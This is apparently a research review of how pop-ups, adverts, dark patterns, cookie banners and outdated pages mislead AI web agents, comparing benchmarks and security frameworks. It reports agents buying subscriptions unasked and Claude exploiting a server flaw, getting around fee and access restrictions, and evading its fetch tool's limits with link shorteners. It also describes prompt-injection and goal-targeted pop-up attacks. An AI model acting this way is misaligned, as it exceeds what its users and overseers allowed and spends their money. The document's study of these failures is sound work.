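| GLM-4v | 28.4% | 59.1% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 0.0% |

The averages give each scene the same weight, although pop-ups make up more than half of the screens. If every screen counted equally, GPT-4o's rate would be about 7% and GLM-4v's about 43%.

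A low distraction rate can mean that a model was too weak to follow the distraction. GLM-4v had a distraction rate of zero for chat messages, but all of its answers there were invalid. SeeClick, a model trained specifically to operate screens, gave distracted answers 6.8% of the time and invalid answers 47% of the time.

### Why a list of buttons made GPT-4o worse

Ma and colleagues then checked whether the models were choosing badly because they had trouble reading the screen. They repeated the tests with a written list of the available actions, which didn't say which ones were distractions. On the pop-up screens, the results were:

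| Model | Input | Correct | Distracted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Screenshot | 86.6% | 6.5% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | Screenshot and list | 73.0% | 26.0% | 0.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Screenshot | 77.3% | 11.9% | 10.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Screenshot and list | 77.9% | 21.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4V | Screenshot | 67.4% | 6.6% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4V | Screenshot and list | 83.3% | 16.3% | 0.5% |

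The list almost eliminated invalid answers. GPT-4V mostly gave correct answers instead, while Claude's share of distracted answers rose by about as much as its share of invalid answers fell. GPT-4o had given few invalid answers without the list, so most of its new distracted answers must have come from screens it had previously got right.

Ma and colleagues conclude that better perception doesn't stop agents from being distracted, and that developers should be careful when turning visual information into text. One plausible reason is that a pop-up is recognizable in a screenshot by the box over the page and the cross in the corner. In a text list, "Claim your coupon" and the cross are just two options, and claiming a coupon sounds more useful. The team didn't test this explanation.

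The list did help in the chat scene, where GPT-4o's correct answers rose from 25% to 67%, but its distracted answers also rose, from 19% to 30%. GPT-4o did worse on pop-ups when it wrote its own list before choosing, with 16% of its answers distracted and 46% invalid.

### How benign the screens were

GPT-4 wrote the distractions to suggest a goal other than the user's. Every screen therefore contained a competing suggestion, which not every web page does. The experimenters also wanted to see whether agents would follow the suggestion, so the screens are only a proxy for benign artifacts.

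The pop-ups are fairly typical of benign web content, since real shops interrupt visitors with offers unrelated to why they came. The chat messages are less typical because they gave explicit directions based on Discord's manual, so they read much like an indirect prompt injection. Similar messages on a real screen would still be benign if one person had written them to help another.

The fake search results and products are the weakest match for ordinary clutter because they are more like spam. The agent could identify them only by judging what looked plausible. A shopper who picks an attractive product from a list of recommendations isn't normally making a mistake.

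In a smaller test, covering only eight goals, the team rewrote the pop-up's "accept" button to suit the user's goal, as an attacker who knew the goal could. GPT-4o's distraction rate rose from 5% to 39%. An ordinary shop doesn't know what the agent's user wants, so 5% is the better guide to the effect of its pop-ups. But emotional wording on the "reject" button raised the rate to 33%, and many apps already use such wording on people.

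The study also stopped after one click and didn't measure the consequences. An agent that opens an advert can often go back, but it may encounter several pop-ups in one task. If it had a 6.5% chance of following each one, and its errors were independent, it would follow at least one of five about 29% of the time.

### Adverts and cookie banners

Agents seem to ignore many traditional adverts. In *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) built a copy of an Austrian newspaper's website and gave agents tasks such as taking out a subscription. In 120 runs with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the agents used a strip marked "Order Now" or the "Subscribe" link at the top. They never clicked the side banners, which also led to the subscription page.

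This was probably because the agents didn't notice the banners, not because they showed good judgement. The banners were pictures inside links, and the agents relied heavily on the page's code. When the team put a real button on each banner and removed the competition from the bottom strip, the agents could use the banners, and they chose the left one. *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?* (2025), an earlier test on a hotel-booking site, similarly found that agents preferred clearly marked facts such as prices to visual or emotional appeals.

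The same agents could be careless with money. When entering a prize draw required a purchase, GPT-4o and Claude bought a subscription in every trial and Gemini did so in 70%. The prompts included card details "if you need it", which the models may have taken as permission to buy. Nitu and colleagues, who wanted to help advertisers reach agents, recommend features such as hidden text labels. An advert with labels added for that purpose would no longer be benign.

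Cookie banners are harder to ignore because they often block the page. In *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026), a study of automated browsing on live websites, pages contacted about nine new domains within ten seconds of a confirmed click on a consent banner, compared with an average of 0.4 after other clicks on the same sites. An agent can therefore complete its task and still expose the user to much more tracking. Whether that is an error depends on what the user would have chosen.

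### Pop-ups and disguised adverts on live shopping sites

Some sites use dark patterns, which are designs that trick people into buying or agreeing to things they don't want. Dark patterns aimed at human customers still count as benign web artifacts. Ersoy and colleagues cite a 2024 review by the US Federal Trade Commission and its international partners, which found at least one possible dark pattern in nearly 76% of the websites and apps examined.

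Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SusBench*, added such designs to 55 live websites, mostly shops, and compared five agents with 29 people. Of the participants, 25 thought the designs belonged to the sites. The table shows how often people and four of the agents avoided them:

| Design | People | Browser Use with GPT-5 | Browser Use with Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenAI's agent | Anthropic's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
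| Pop-up advert | 86.2% | 100% | 96.6% | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Advert disguised as part of the page | 60.0% | 69.0% | 45.2% | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| Extra selected in advance | 44.1% | 36.7% | 13.3% | 24.1% | 18.8% |
| All nine designs | 67.5% | 68.3% | 63.8% | 63.7% | 62.4% |

Browser Use, an open-source agent, received both screenshots and page elements, while the other two agents received only screenshots. Guo and colleagues looked at the recorded runs to find out why the results differed. Some pop-ups had a close button that was hard to see, but Browser Use found it in the page's code and drew a box around it. But with disguised adverts, Browser Use sometimes boxed the fake button without the small "Advertisement" label above it, so the model took the button for a real one.

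The team had only about 30 tasks for each design, and no difference between two agents, or between an agent and people, was statistically significant within a single design. The differences between designs were much clearer. People and agents both did well against guilt-inducing messages and fake popularity claims, but usually missed hidden fees and preselected extras. To avoid an extra that is already in the basket, a person or agent has to remove it without any instruction on the page to do so.

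### Whether stronger agents resist better

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) reports much worse results for agents. The test had 600 generated tasks and 100 from saved copies of real websites. Manipulative designs succeeded against agents in 60–79% of attempts on the generated tasks, compared with 31% for people. On the real websites, they succeeded in 55–71% of attempts for agents and 33% for people. The agents completed almost every generated task when the team removed the manipulative design.

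Differences in the tasks probably explain why agents matched people in one study and did far worse in the other, since the two studies used some of the same models. In *SusBench*, fake popularity claims promoted something the user hadn't asked for, and agents avoided them more than 90% of the time. Cuvin and colleagues included vaguer goals, such as buying the "best" air fryer, for which a popularity claim or a sale price looks like useful evidence. They also used an agent's attempts to make the generated designs harder, so those designs don't purely reflect what shops do to people. Results on real websites were similar, which suggests that this didn't matter much.

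Cuvin and colleagues also report that more capable models were easier to manipulate. The designs' success rate rose from 38.5% for the smallest Qwen2.5-VL model to 73.7% for the largest, and from 37.6% to 71.2% when Gemini 2.5 Flash could use 16,384 reasoning tokens instead of 256. In one run with the larger allowance, Gemini closed a pop-up for an air fryer but later treated it as a sign that the product was worthwhile. With the smaller allowance, it had dismissed the pop-up as marketing.

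Much of this increase may come from agents getting further through the task. With 256 reasoning tokens, Gemini completed 16.4% of the tasks, so at least 46% of its attempts ended in neither completion nor manipulation. With 16,384 tokens, it completed 26.9%, and the share ending in neither could have been close to zero. If no attempt ended in both, the designs manipulated Gemini in 70% of the attempts that had either outcome with 256 tokens, and in 73% with 16,384.

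Ersoy and colleagues found direct evidence for this explanation. They tested six agents on four purpose-built websites, and a single manipulative design succeeded 41% of the time on average. Browser Use and Skyvern, two of the most capable agents, fell for about 70% of the designs, while WebArena and Agent-E fell for less than 15%. The team also watched 50 recordings in which weaker agents avoided the design but failed the task. In most of them, the agent got stuck or stopped before the design could affect it.

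Several distractions together can also affect an agent more than one alone. Browser Use ignored an advert for political donations when the advert was the only manipulative design on a news site, but clicked "donate now" when three pop-up boxes also appeared. The agent was working without screenshots and seemed to be clicking behind the boxes with no clear plan.

### Current agents

In the most recent test, *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran seven agents on 207 web and phone tasks, once under clean conditions and once with one of 42 disturbances, such as cookie banners, autoplaying videos, tiny close buttons and incoming calls. Six agents used GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's agent used Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had three attempts per task, of up to ten steps each, and a task counted as complete if any attempt succeeded.

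Every agent did worse with the disturbances. The best web agent completed 85.6% of tasks without them and 71.4% with them. WebVoyager had the largest proportional drop of the web agents, from 31.3% to 17.9%. Two phone agents each started at 40%, but one fell to 25.7% and the other to 8.6%. There were only 35 phone tasks, so the second agent went from completing 14 tasks to completing three.

Changes to a page's appearance reduced completed tasks the least, by 16%, while delays and interruptions reduced them by 35%. Agents that succeeded under both conditions still took quite different routes. Tiny close buttons caused the largest detours, so a pop-up can waste time and money without making the task fail.

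The share of attempts without an unsafe action fell from 98.6% to 78.6% for Anthropic's agent. The disturbances that Wu and colleagues describe as non-adversarial include fake search bars and invisible frames that intercept clicks, and some lead to a page with a message that the agent has been hijacked. Cookie banners rarely do anything like this, so the drop should be interpreted with some caution.

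Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* that harmless-looking icons could draw clicks away from the right target in 19 models when someone chose and placed them carefully. Icons placed at random rarely attracted a click, which is somewhat reassuring about ordinary clutter. Real adverts fall between the two, because advertisers choose their wording and position to attract people.

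None of these newer studies reran Ma and colleagues' screens, so they can't show exactly how much the weakness has shrunk. Agents that receive both a screenshot and the page's code now seem to handle simple pop-up adverts well. The evidence of improvement is much weaker for preselected extras, hidden costs and interruptions. A current commercial agent may do better, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are no longer the newest models and some of the agent software that Wu and colleagues tested dates from 2023 and 2024.

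### What the remedies did

Ma and colleagues trained a small Llama model to give priority to text marked as the user's goal. In the chat scene, correct answers rose from 31.8% to 40.9% and distracted answers fell from 61.8% to 53.6%. The training changed almost nothing on pop-ups. The team suggests this is because declining an offer has little obvious connection to the user's goal, so emphasising the goal doesn't help the model choose the right button. Telling the untrained model about the priority made its chat results worse.

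Warnings about manipulative designs work better, but leave a large problem. Cuvin and colleagues tried adding definitions and examples to the agent's instructions. They also tried a second model that inspected each page and told the agent which elements to avoid. These are the averages for four models:

| Protection | Tasks completed | Reduction in successful manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | – |
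| Definitions and examples | 42.6% | 12% |
| Second model | 58.3% | 28.6% |

The second model helped most against false urgency and popularity claims, which are easy to see. It helped less than the written warning when the trick relied on misleading wording. Some agents recognised a trick and still fell for it. One worked out that "oppose not allowing" means "allow", but still chose the answer that shared the user's data. Every page in this comparison contained a manipulative design, so the comparison doesn't show how often the warnings would make an agent reject an offer its user wanted.

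Ersoy and colleagues found that a general warning reduced manipulation less than exact instructions for avoiding a particular design. The exact instructions cut successful manipulation by about 32%, but the designs still manipulated agents 43% of the time, and agents completed only 39.4% of the tasks. The trial was small and covered only two scenarios. Exact instructions are also hard to give in practice, because a user would rarely know in advance which trick to describe.

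They also suggest removing known adverts and pop-ups with a content blocker before the agent reads the page, but didn't test this. A blocker would remove the prize draw from the library's website, but would have more trouble with a warranty that a shop adds to the basket. They suggest the agent may need to ask the user about cookie banners, since some people accept certain cookies to make a site work better.

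## How often these artifacts cause errors

GPT-4o followed the distraction on 6.5% of the pop-up screens in Ma and colleagues' test. That doesn't reveal how many real tasks pop-ups spoil, because every screen in that part of the test had one. The missing step is a multiplication:

errors per task = chance of meeting the artifact × chance of erring once the system has met it

Nobody seems to have published how often agents encounter pop-ups, so the two exposure rates here are hypothetical. An agent with a 6.5% chance of following a pop-up would make a wrong click in about one task in 50 if it encountered one pop-up in 30% of its tasks, and in about one task in 500 if it encountered one in 3%.

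The second factor also needs a correction, because systems make mistakes even when no artifact is present. Walters and colleagues therefore added control questions about facts that hadn't changed. On the changed facts, 9.4% of qwen3-8b's answers had a citation that contradicted them. On the control facts the rate was 4.0%, so the change accounts for only about five percentage points. For the other six configurations the control rate was at most 0.5%, so the change accounts for nearly all of their contradictory citations.

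Models can make many of the same errors without the artifact. Phan and Nguyen gave small models a current Wikipedia passage about Vietnam's provinces together with an outdated passage written from a template. The models gave outdated answers to 32–62% of 220 questions. With only the current passage, they gave outdated answers to 1–34%. The outdated passage can therefore explain less than half of the outdated answers from the model at 34%.

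AI systems don't always make more errors when they encounter an artifact more often. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini the correct pages plus 5, 10, 15 or 20 outdated ones, and it answered 62.5%, 57.8%, 60.9% and 57.8% of 64 questions correctly, respectively. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. To estimate the effect of outdated pages, it may be enough to know whether a task involves any. Pop-ups are different because an agent has to deal with each one.

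### Why most experiments measure only the second factor

Most experiments on these artifacts ensure that the AI system always encounters one. For example, Walters and colleagues chose facts because they had changed, and Ma and colleagues put a distraction on every screen.

If an artifact appears in 1% of tasks, a team needs to run about 10,000 ordinary tasks to observe it 100 times. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares agents on shared benchmarks, lists costs of $171 to $1,610 for running an agent on 300 live-website tasks. At those prices, running one agent on 10,000 tasks would cost roughly $5,700 to $54,000.

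*BrowserArena* (2025) began with ordinary browsing. It collected people's step-by-step comments on agents' runs and grouped them, which revealed three prominent problems: solving CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out), closing pop-up banners, and direct navigation. To study each problem, the researchers then wrote a larger set of tasks that were likely to produce it. This is a sensible way to compare models, but because the tasks were chosen to produce these problems, the resulting rates are much higher than an ordinary user should expect.

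A few measurements cover only the first factor. Chen and colleagues found unread JSON-LD blocks on about 40% of popular homepages, but didn't measure how many answers were worse as a result. The visible page often repeats what the block contains, so the share of answers affected may be much smaller than 40%.

The table below lists the main figures for each artifact. "Unmeasured" means that no published figure seems to exist.

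| Artifact | Chance of meeting it | Chance of an error once met | Errors per answer in a real product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old stored copy | 65% of Anthropic's answers about busy homepages used a copy over an hour old; unmeasured for ordinary questions | About 1 in 7 for news, with an eleven-hour-old copy (rough estimate) | Unmeasured |
| Outdated page or snippet | Unmeasured | 6.4% of snippet-only answers, for facts that had changed | Unmeasured |
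| Reprinted news | 18.9% of sampled articles had a near-copy elsewhere; unmeasured for search results | phi4 accepted 90% of false claims with three copies, 21% with one report | 33.2% of 256 Yuanbao answers cited one origin as several |
| Keyword stuffing | Unmeasured | Wrong grades: about 26% for GPT-4, at most 1% for GPT-4o in another test. Wrong answers: unmeasured | Unmeasured |
| Satire, bylines, shared names | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |
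| Boilerplate and template text | Extractors kept 2.4–22.8% of boilerplate phrases | Unmeasured on web pages | Unmeasured |
| Pop-ups, adverts, chat messages | Unmeasured | 6.5% of pop-up screens for GPT-4o, 59.1% for GLM-4v | Unmeasured |

Only the row for reprinted news has an entry in the last column, and it counts answers that overstated their support, not false answers. The row for stored copies comes closest to a full estimate of wrong answers. If half of all news questions drew on eleven-hour-old copies, about 7% of the answers would be wrong for that reason. The one-half figure is a guess, and only the vendors have the logs needed to measure the actual share.

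The measured chance of an error once a system meets an artifact also depends on which questions the researchers asked. Only 47 of Walters and colleagues' 225 facts were about sports, but these accounted for a large share of the stale answers. The error rate would probably be lower than 6.4% for a service whose users rarely ask about footballers, and higher for one built for sports fans.

### What researchers blame when web agents fail

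Benchmarks that give agents whole tasks avoid the multiplication, because a failed task reflects both factors. But someone has to decide why each task failed.

On live websites, agents often fail before they have read much. *OpenWebRL* (2026) manually sorted 100 failed runs from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark with 300 tasks on 136 live websites. It attributed 51% of the failures to pages that didn't load, access restrictions and CAPTCHAs, 27% to faulty reasoning or missing knowledge, and 13% to clicking the wrong thing or misjudging what a click had done. It had no separate category for misleading content.

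Blocked pages also hide other problems, since an agent stopped by a CAPTCHA never reaches the cookie banner behind it. *OpenWebRL* ran these tests without a service that helps automated browsers avoid blocks. With one, agents would probably have reached more pages and encountered more artifacts.

*An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), the paper that introduced Online-Mind2Web, found that most agents at the time completed only about 30% of the tasks. It attributed their failures to trouble with numbers and dates, lack of exploration, and heavy use of keyword search. These are all weaknesses of the agents, although an old date on a page might well contribute to a mistake about dates.

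*Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* (2025) classified the errors of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that is now obsolete. In 20.3% of them, the agent confused similar-looking elements because the compressed HTML it received didn't contain enough detail to tell them apart. The largest group, at 39.2%, arguably weren't errors, because the agent took reasonable actions that didn't match the recorded answer, such as opening the Nike brand page instead of "Shoes" when the task was to buy Nike shoes. The percentages are consistent with a total of 79 errors, about 31 of them in this group.

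### How a misleading page becomes the agent's mistake

*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed analysis of research agents. It covers 1,243 runs in which eight open-weight models, tested on five sets of difficult search questions, ended with a wrong answer. Four annotators divided the runs among themselves, and a language model suggested where the error might be. For each run, the annotator chose one root cause, defined as the earliest and most direct mechanism behind the failure.

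| Root cause | Share of failures | Artifacts that might contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Mishandling candidate answers | 27.2% | Reprints that make one candidate look better supported |
| Never looking for the decisive evidence | 22.8% | Stuffed or outdated pages that crowd out better ones |
| Accepting an answer that breaks a condition in the question | 19.1% | Probably few |
| Relying on an unverified source | 16.5% | Outdated snippets, jokes, reprints |
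| Attaching a fact to the wrong person or thing | 11.3% | Shared names, bylines |
| Answering without support | 3.0% | Content the model never received |

The last column is an inference from the category definitions, since Liang and colleagues didn't record what was wrong with the pages. The two categories most closely connected to benign artifacts add up to about 28% of failures. The actual share caused by artifacts could be higher, because they could contribute to the other categories too, or lower, because an agent can misread a page that has nothing wrong with it.

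The annotation rules required the critical error to be one of the agent's own messages, never a message containing search results or page text, so annotators could not attribute an error to a page. When a search returned misleading evidence, the annotator marked the search if it was a bad one, and otherwise marked the first message in which the agent misused the evidence. This suits the study's purpose of finding points where a developer could repair the agent. However, a wrong answer caused by an old page can get the same label as one caused by careless reading of a current page.

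Other classifications work in a similar way. *Fara-1.5* (2026), a paper on agents that operate computers, lists misinterpreting a page under hallucination. Its category for environment failure covers broken pages, CAPTCHAs and login walls. *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) criticises this approach in general, arguing that existing methods identify which action was wrong but never check whether the problem was in what the agent observed. The paper mainly addresses agents that reread too much page text, but the criticism applies equally to misleading content.

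GPT-5.6 Luna mistakenly named PayPal's former chief executive after reading only search results, and an annotator could label this error in three ways. Liang and colleagues count trusting a snippet as relying on an unverified source. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026) examines deep-research agents, which search repeatedly and write long answers. Its two annotators found that most failures involved finding sources. The main errors in that group included "consulting the wrong evidence," which would fit Luna's case. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) has a category for failures of verification, which would also fit. All three labels are fair, but none would record that PayPal's website still had the old article.

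Labels assigned by models need extra caution. For *Mr.LHDR* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks with images and text, a language model classified 17,409 failed steps by 25 systems. The commonest label for deep-research systems was "knowledge override", which suggests that a model's prior beliefs displaced the evidence it had found. But when Liang and colleagues tested leading models on assigning root causes, the best result matched the human label only 54.8% of the time. (Some of the disagreement may be the humans' fault. Only one person labelled each run, so nobody knows how often two would have agreed.)

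Counting failed steps can also overstate the number of separate causes, because later steps often depend on earlier ones and a single bad page near the start could make several steps fail. In *Mr.LHDR*, the failure rate rose from 48.8% in the first third of a task's steps to 69.3% in the last third.

Rerunning the task with and without the distracting pages is a better way to find the cause. When Hu and colleagues did this, their automatic labels agreed closely with human checks (Cohen's kappa 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). The same method would work for a pop-up or cookie notice if someone had saved the page.

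The shares from that study don't apply to everyday questions. Of its 144 questions, 64 came from a collection whose writers revised each question until leading models consistently failed. With the same search tool, GPT-5.4 got 45.3% of those wrong, compared with 14.3% of the 49 questions from an easier collection.

### Clean test sites and expired answers

Researchers who want repeatable tests often host the websites themselves, as in the widely used benchmark WebArena. Its sites include a shop and a content management system, but they don't carry real advertising or accumulate old news. AI systems tested on such sites therefore have almost no chance of encountering many benign artifacts, so a low failure rate doesn't show that they can handle them.

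*WebXSkill* (2026) tested an agent on WebArena that reuses recorded sequences of actions, called skills. It attributed 38% of the failures to reasoning after a skill had worked correctly and 36% to not using a skill at all. In the content management system, skills often ended with a failed click meant to dismiss a menu that covered part of the page, somewhat like a pop-up, but 80% of the affected tasks still succeeded.

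*WAREX* (2025) adds real-web faults to existing benchmark sites. Its software sits between the agent and the site and introduces ten-second delays, server errors, and pages that load with broken buttons. The researchers expect a good agent to refresh the page, as a person would. These faults obstruct an agent rather than mislead it, but the same software could add adverts or out-of-date notices. If somebody also measured how often these appear on the real web, the test could add them at that rate and measure how often they cause errors.

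Tests on live websites include adverts, but the correct answers change over time. *WebFovea* (2026) reports on 100 tasks on live sites, of which at least one version of the agent answered about 55 correctly. For 13 tasks, the recorded answer was out of date or used a different definition, such as global warming potential over 20 years instead of 100. Another 16 sites were unreachable from the researchers' network. Only three tasks failed because the agent made a wrong decision or couldn't find the right path. The categories overlap and the counts are approximate, but problems with the recorded answers may explain more than a quarter of the apparent failures.

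Hu and colleagues found the same problem in their question sets. Of the recorded answers that were wrong, 76% were wrong because the facts had changed, and for another 10%, the page that had once supported the answer no longer did.

An expired answer can also hide errors. If a benchmark's answer key still named Alex Chriss as PayPal's chief executive, an agent that found the current announcement would lose a point, and one that relied on the old article would gain one. *WebFovea* suggests storing each answer with a dated screenshot of the evidence. This would let a later researcher see what had changed, though it wouldn't keep the answer current.

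Liang and colleagues avoided the problem by discarding 431 of the 1,674 answers graded wrong, or about 26%. The discarded cases included expired or ambiguous reference answers, correct answers that the grader had rejected, and runs in which every useful page was unreachable. Removing them made the labels more reliable but the sample less like ordinary use.

### Audits of finished products

Auditors ask a product questions and check the answers, so an audit measures errors per answer directly. The largest recent example for news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, carried out with the BBC. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries assessed ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages.

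According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of them and a problem of some kind in 81%. Sourcing was a problem in 31%. According to the EBU's press release (2025), Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

The most relevant figure for benign artifacts is that 20% of the answers had major accuracy problems. These problems included both outdated information and details that the assistant invented, so misleading pages must have caused serious factual errors in fewer than 20% of the answers. The published figures don't show how much lower the share was.

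It is hard to be more precise because the same wrong answer can have several causes. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, from Germany's international broadcaster DW, reports that assistants named Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office, and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had replaced him. An assistant could have got either name from an old article, an old stored copy of a current page, or its own training. The journalists could not tell which from the answer alone, and they did not see the text the assistant had read.

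ASIS International also reports that some answers presented opinion or satire as fact. This is evidence that the rock-eating advice of 2024 wasn't a unique case, although a count would have been more useful. The EBU and BBC refer to a separate toolkit with a detailed taxonomy of the errors assistants make with news. A taxonomy can help editors describe what is wrong with an answer, but tracing the error to a page requires a record of the pages that went into the answer.

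The products have changed since these tests. The share of answers to BBC questions with significant problems fell from 51% in a February 2025 study to 37% in the later one. Current models probably do better still, though they may have improved at different rates on invented details and outdated pages.

Google's 2024 figure of fewer than one content policy violation in 7 million queries excludes ordinary factual errors, such as naming last year's chancellor as the current one, so it can't be compared directly with the audit's finding of major accuracy problems in one answer in five. The audit also covered only questions about news, where facts change quickly, while Google's figure covered every kind of query that produced an overview.

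Tests from 2026 come closer to tracing errors, but their questions are more artificial. Luna's 93.5% accuracy with live search is for short questions about facts known to have changed. Hu and colleagues' 70.1% for GPT-5.4 is for questions that mostly need several steps. Neither sample is suitable for estimating how often an ordinary user gets a wrong answer.

Chen and colleagues' test on busy homepages might be a model for a better audit, because it compared each answer with one based on a freshly fetched copy of the page. An auditor could test news questions in a similar way by saving the pages behind each wrong answer, correcting or removing the suspect page, and asking again. For most products, only the vendor could run this test properly, because outsiders can't control which pages the assistant reads.

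### Incident reports and three kinds of cause

Databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor of AI incidents collect reports of harm involving AI. These reports can show that a kind of error happens outside the laboratory, but not how often, because nobody counts the answers that caused no complaint. Small errors, such as the wrong opening hours for a library, are also unlikely to appear because they don't make the news the way a false accusation of a sex crime does.

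Counting benign artifacts in such records requires knowing that a page contributed to the error, what was misleading about it, and whether anyone put that content there to influence an AI system. Press reports rarely establish all of this. Google confirmed which page led to the rock advice, but outsiders could only infer the cause in the case of Martin Bernklau, which is listed in the AI Incident Database.

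Recording intent alone wouldn't solve the problem, because an error marked "unintentional" could have come from a joke, a stale copy, a software fault or a model that ignored a restriction. "Intentional" is just as ambiguous for satire, since the writer intended the false statement but never meant a machine to believe it.

A more useful question is what would have happened if the page had been different. If somebody placed content on it to make the AI system err, an attacker caused the error. If nobody did, but a current or clearer page would have prevented the error, misleading content caused it. If the system would have done the same thing anyway, its own conduct caused the error. An incident can have more than one cause. Luna found an outdated article and also chose not to open any pages, so recording only one cause would leave out part of the explanation.

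Incidents without an attacker are often about conduct. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action by Claude:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
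- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its fetch tool

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effects, and that it considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September.

None of these categories requires a misleading page. A notice that data costs money can be accurate, and a system that looks for a way around the fee may have understood it well, so rewriting the notice wouldn't necessarily change what the system did. The use of link shorteners is a clearer example, because the limit was in Claude's own tool rather than on a website. Counting every web incident without an attacker as a benign artifact would include all of these by mistake.

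An unclear page could still have contributed to some of them. For example, a model might submit a real form because it looks like part of a test. Anthropic left out many details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organisations' systems, so outsiders can't check whether this happened.

Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects real websites from Claude, but it also keeps real adverts, expired pages and cookie banners out of the evaluations. Unless Anthropic supplies saved pages with these features intact, its tests will miss the errors they cause, as the self-hosted benchmarks do.

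## Whether attacker-centred threat models miss these hazards

Security engineers usually begin with a threat model, a statement of who might attack a system, what they can do and what they want. This leaves out the owner of an outdated help page, who wants nothing from the AI system that reads it. A defence built against attackers might still happen to stop some honest mistakes from misleading the system.

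### What the main frameworks cover

OWASP, a non-profit security foundation, publishes the best-known list of security risks for applications built on language models. Several of the ten entries in the current edition, released on 3 August 2026, don't require an attacker (OWASP, 2026).

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), prompt injection covers input from legitimate as well as malicious users, if the input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. SecureLayer7's *OWASP Top 10 LLM And GenAI Security Risks And Preventions* (2026) gives an example of "unintentional injection", in which a company hides instructions in a job description to detect the use of AI, and an applicant's AI assistant triggers them without the applicant knowing. The hidden text isn't a benign web artifact, though,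 because the company wrote it to act on AI systems.

Excessive agency, in third place, covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output. Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for AI agents, notes that this entry applies whatever caused the model to misbehave. The entry would therefore cover an agent buying a subscription because of an ordinary advert.

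Misinformation, in seventh place, is the closest match. It means wrong, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that seems credible enough to influence a person, an automated process or another agent. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* named hallucination, in which the model invents something, as a major cause, along with bias from training data. For the 2026 edition, Infosecurity Magazine mentions hallucinations, ambiguous prompts and biased data. None of these covers a joke, or an accurate article that has gone out of date. One recommended remedy, basing answers on authoritative and current sources, would rule out the old PayPal article that GPT-5.6 Luna cited, but the developer would still have to work out which pages are current.

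For this edition OWASP also compared its experts' votes with a record of real incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents and could classify 6,639 of them. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. Misinformation came near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. Prompt injection came first in the vote, but wouldn't have made the top ten on incidents alone.

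Mend.io, another security company, concludes in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that practitioners are focused on attackers while the most expensive failures have no attacker. The claim about practitioners is a fair reading of the vote, but the claim about expense goes too far because the published comparison ranks categories by number of incidents, not by cost. The misinformation category also includes answers that a model invented, so its incident count doesn't show how many incidents involved a misleading page.

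OWASP instead attributes the low count of prompt injections to a "defense effect", in which security teams work hard to stop them, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if few people were attempting serious attacks.

Other frameworks are narrower by design and cover only attacks, not harm without intent. MITRE's ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques that adversaries use against AI systems, and the US standards agency NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. NIST also has a broader Generative AI Profile for managing risk, but *Agentic AI Security* notes that adapting such guidance to autonomous agents is still a work in progress.

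*AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines a trap as adversarial content designed to manipulate, deceive or exploit an agent that visits it. That definition excludes benign artifacts, but some of the mechanisms the paper describes don't depend on intent. Its "content injection traps" exploit differences between what people see on a page, what software extracts from it and what appears after a script runs. The same differences cause AI search services to miss an honest correction that a publisher displays through JavaScript.

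*Agentic AI Security* is unusual in giving unintentional prompt injection its own category. Its examples are badly worded requests that override the developer's instructions and long conversations in which an agent's behaviour gradually drifts, neither of which involves a web page. The survey's account of indirect prompt injection treats whoever owns or supplies the outside information as the attacker, which leaves no category for a site owner who made a mistake.

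*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches OWASP's 2025 risks with the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software flaws. It finds equivalents for nine of the ten risks. The exception is misinformation, which the paper attributes to how models generate text rather than to software flaws. The paper files misinformation under "content manipulation and social engineering", which people usually do on purpose. A team that plans its work from this table could easily mistake the one entry about honest error for another kind of attack.

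### Two searches for injected instructions

Two scans of the public web in 2026 measured how common injected instructions are. Both used Common Crawl.

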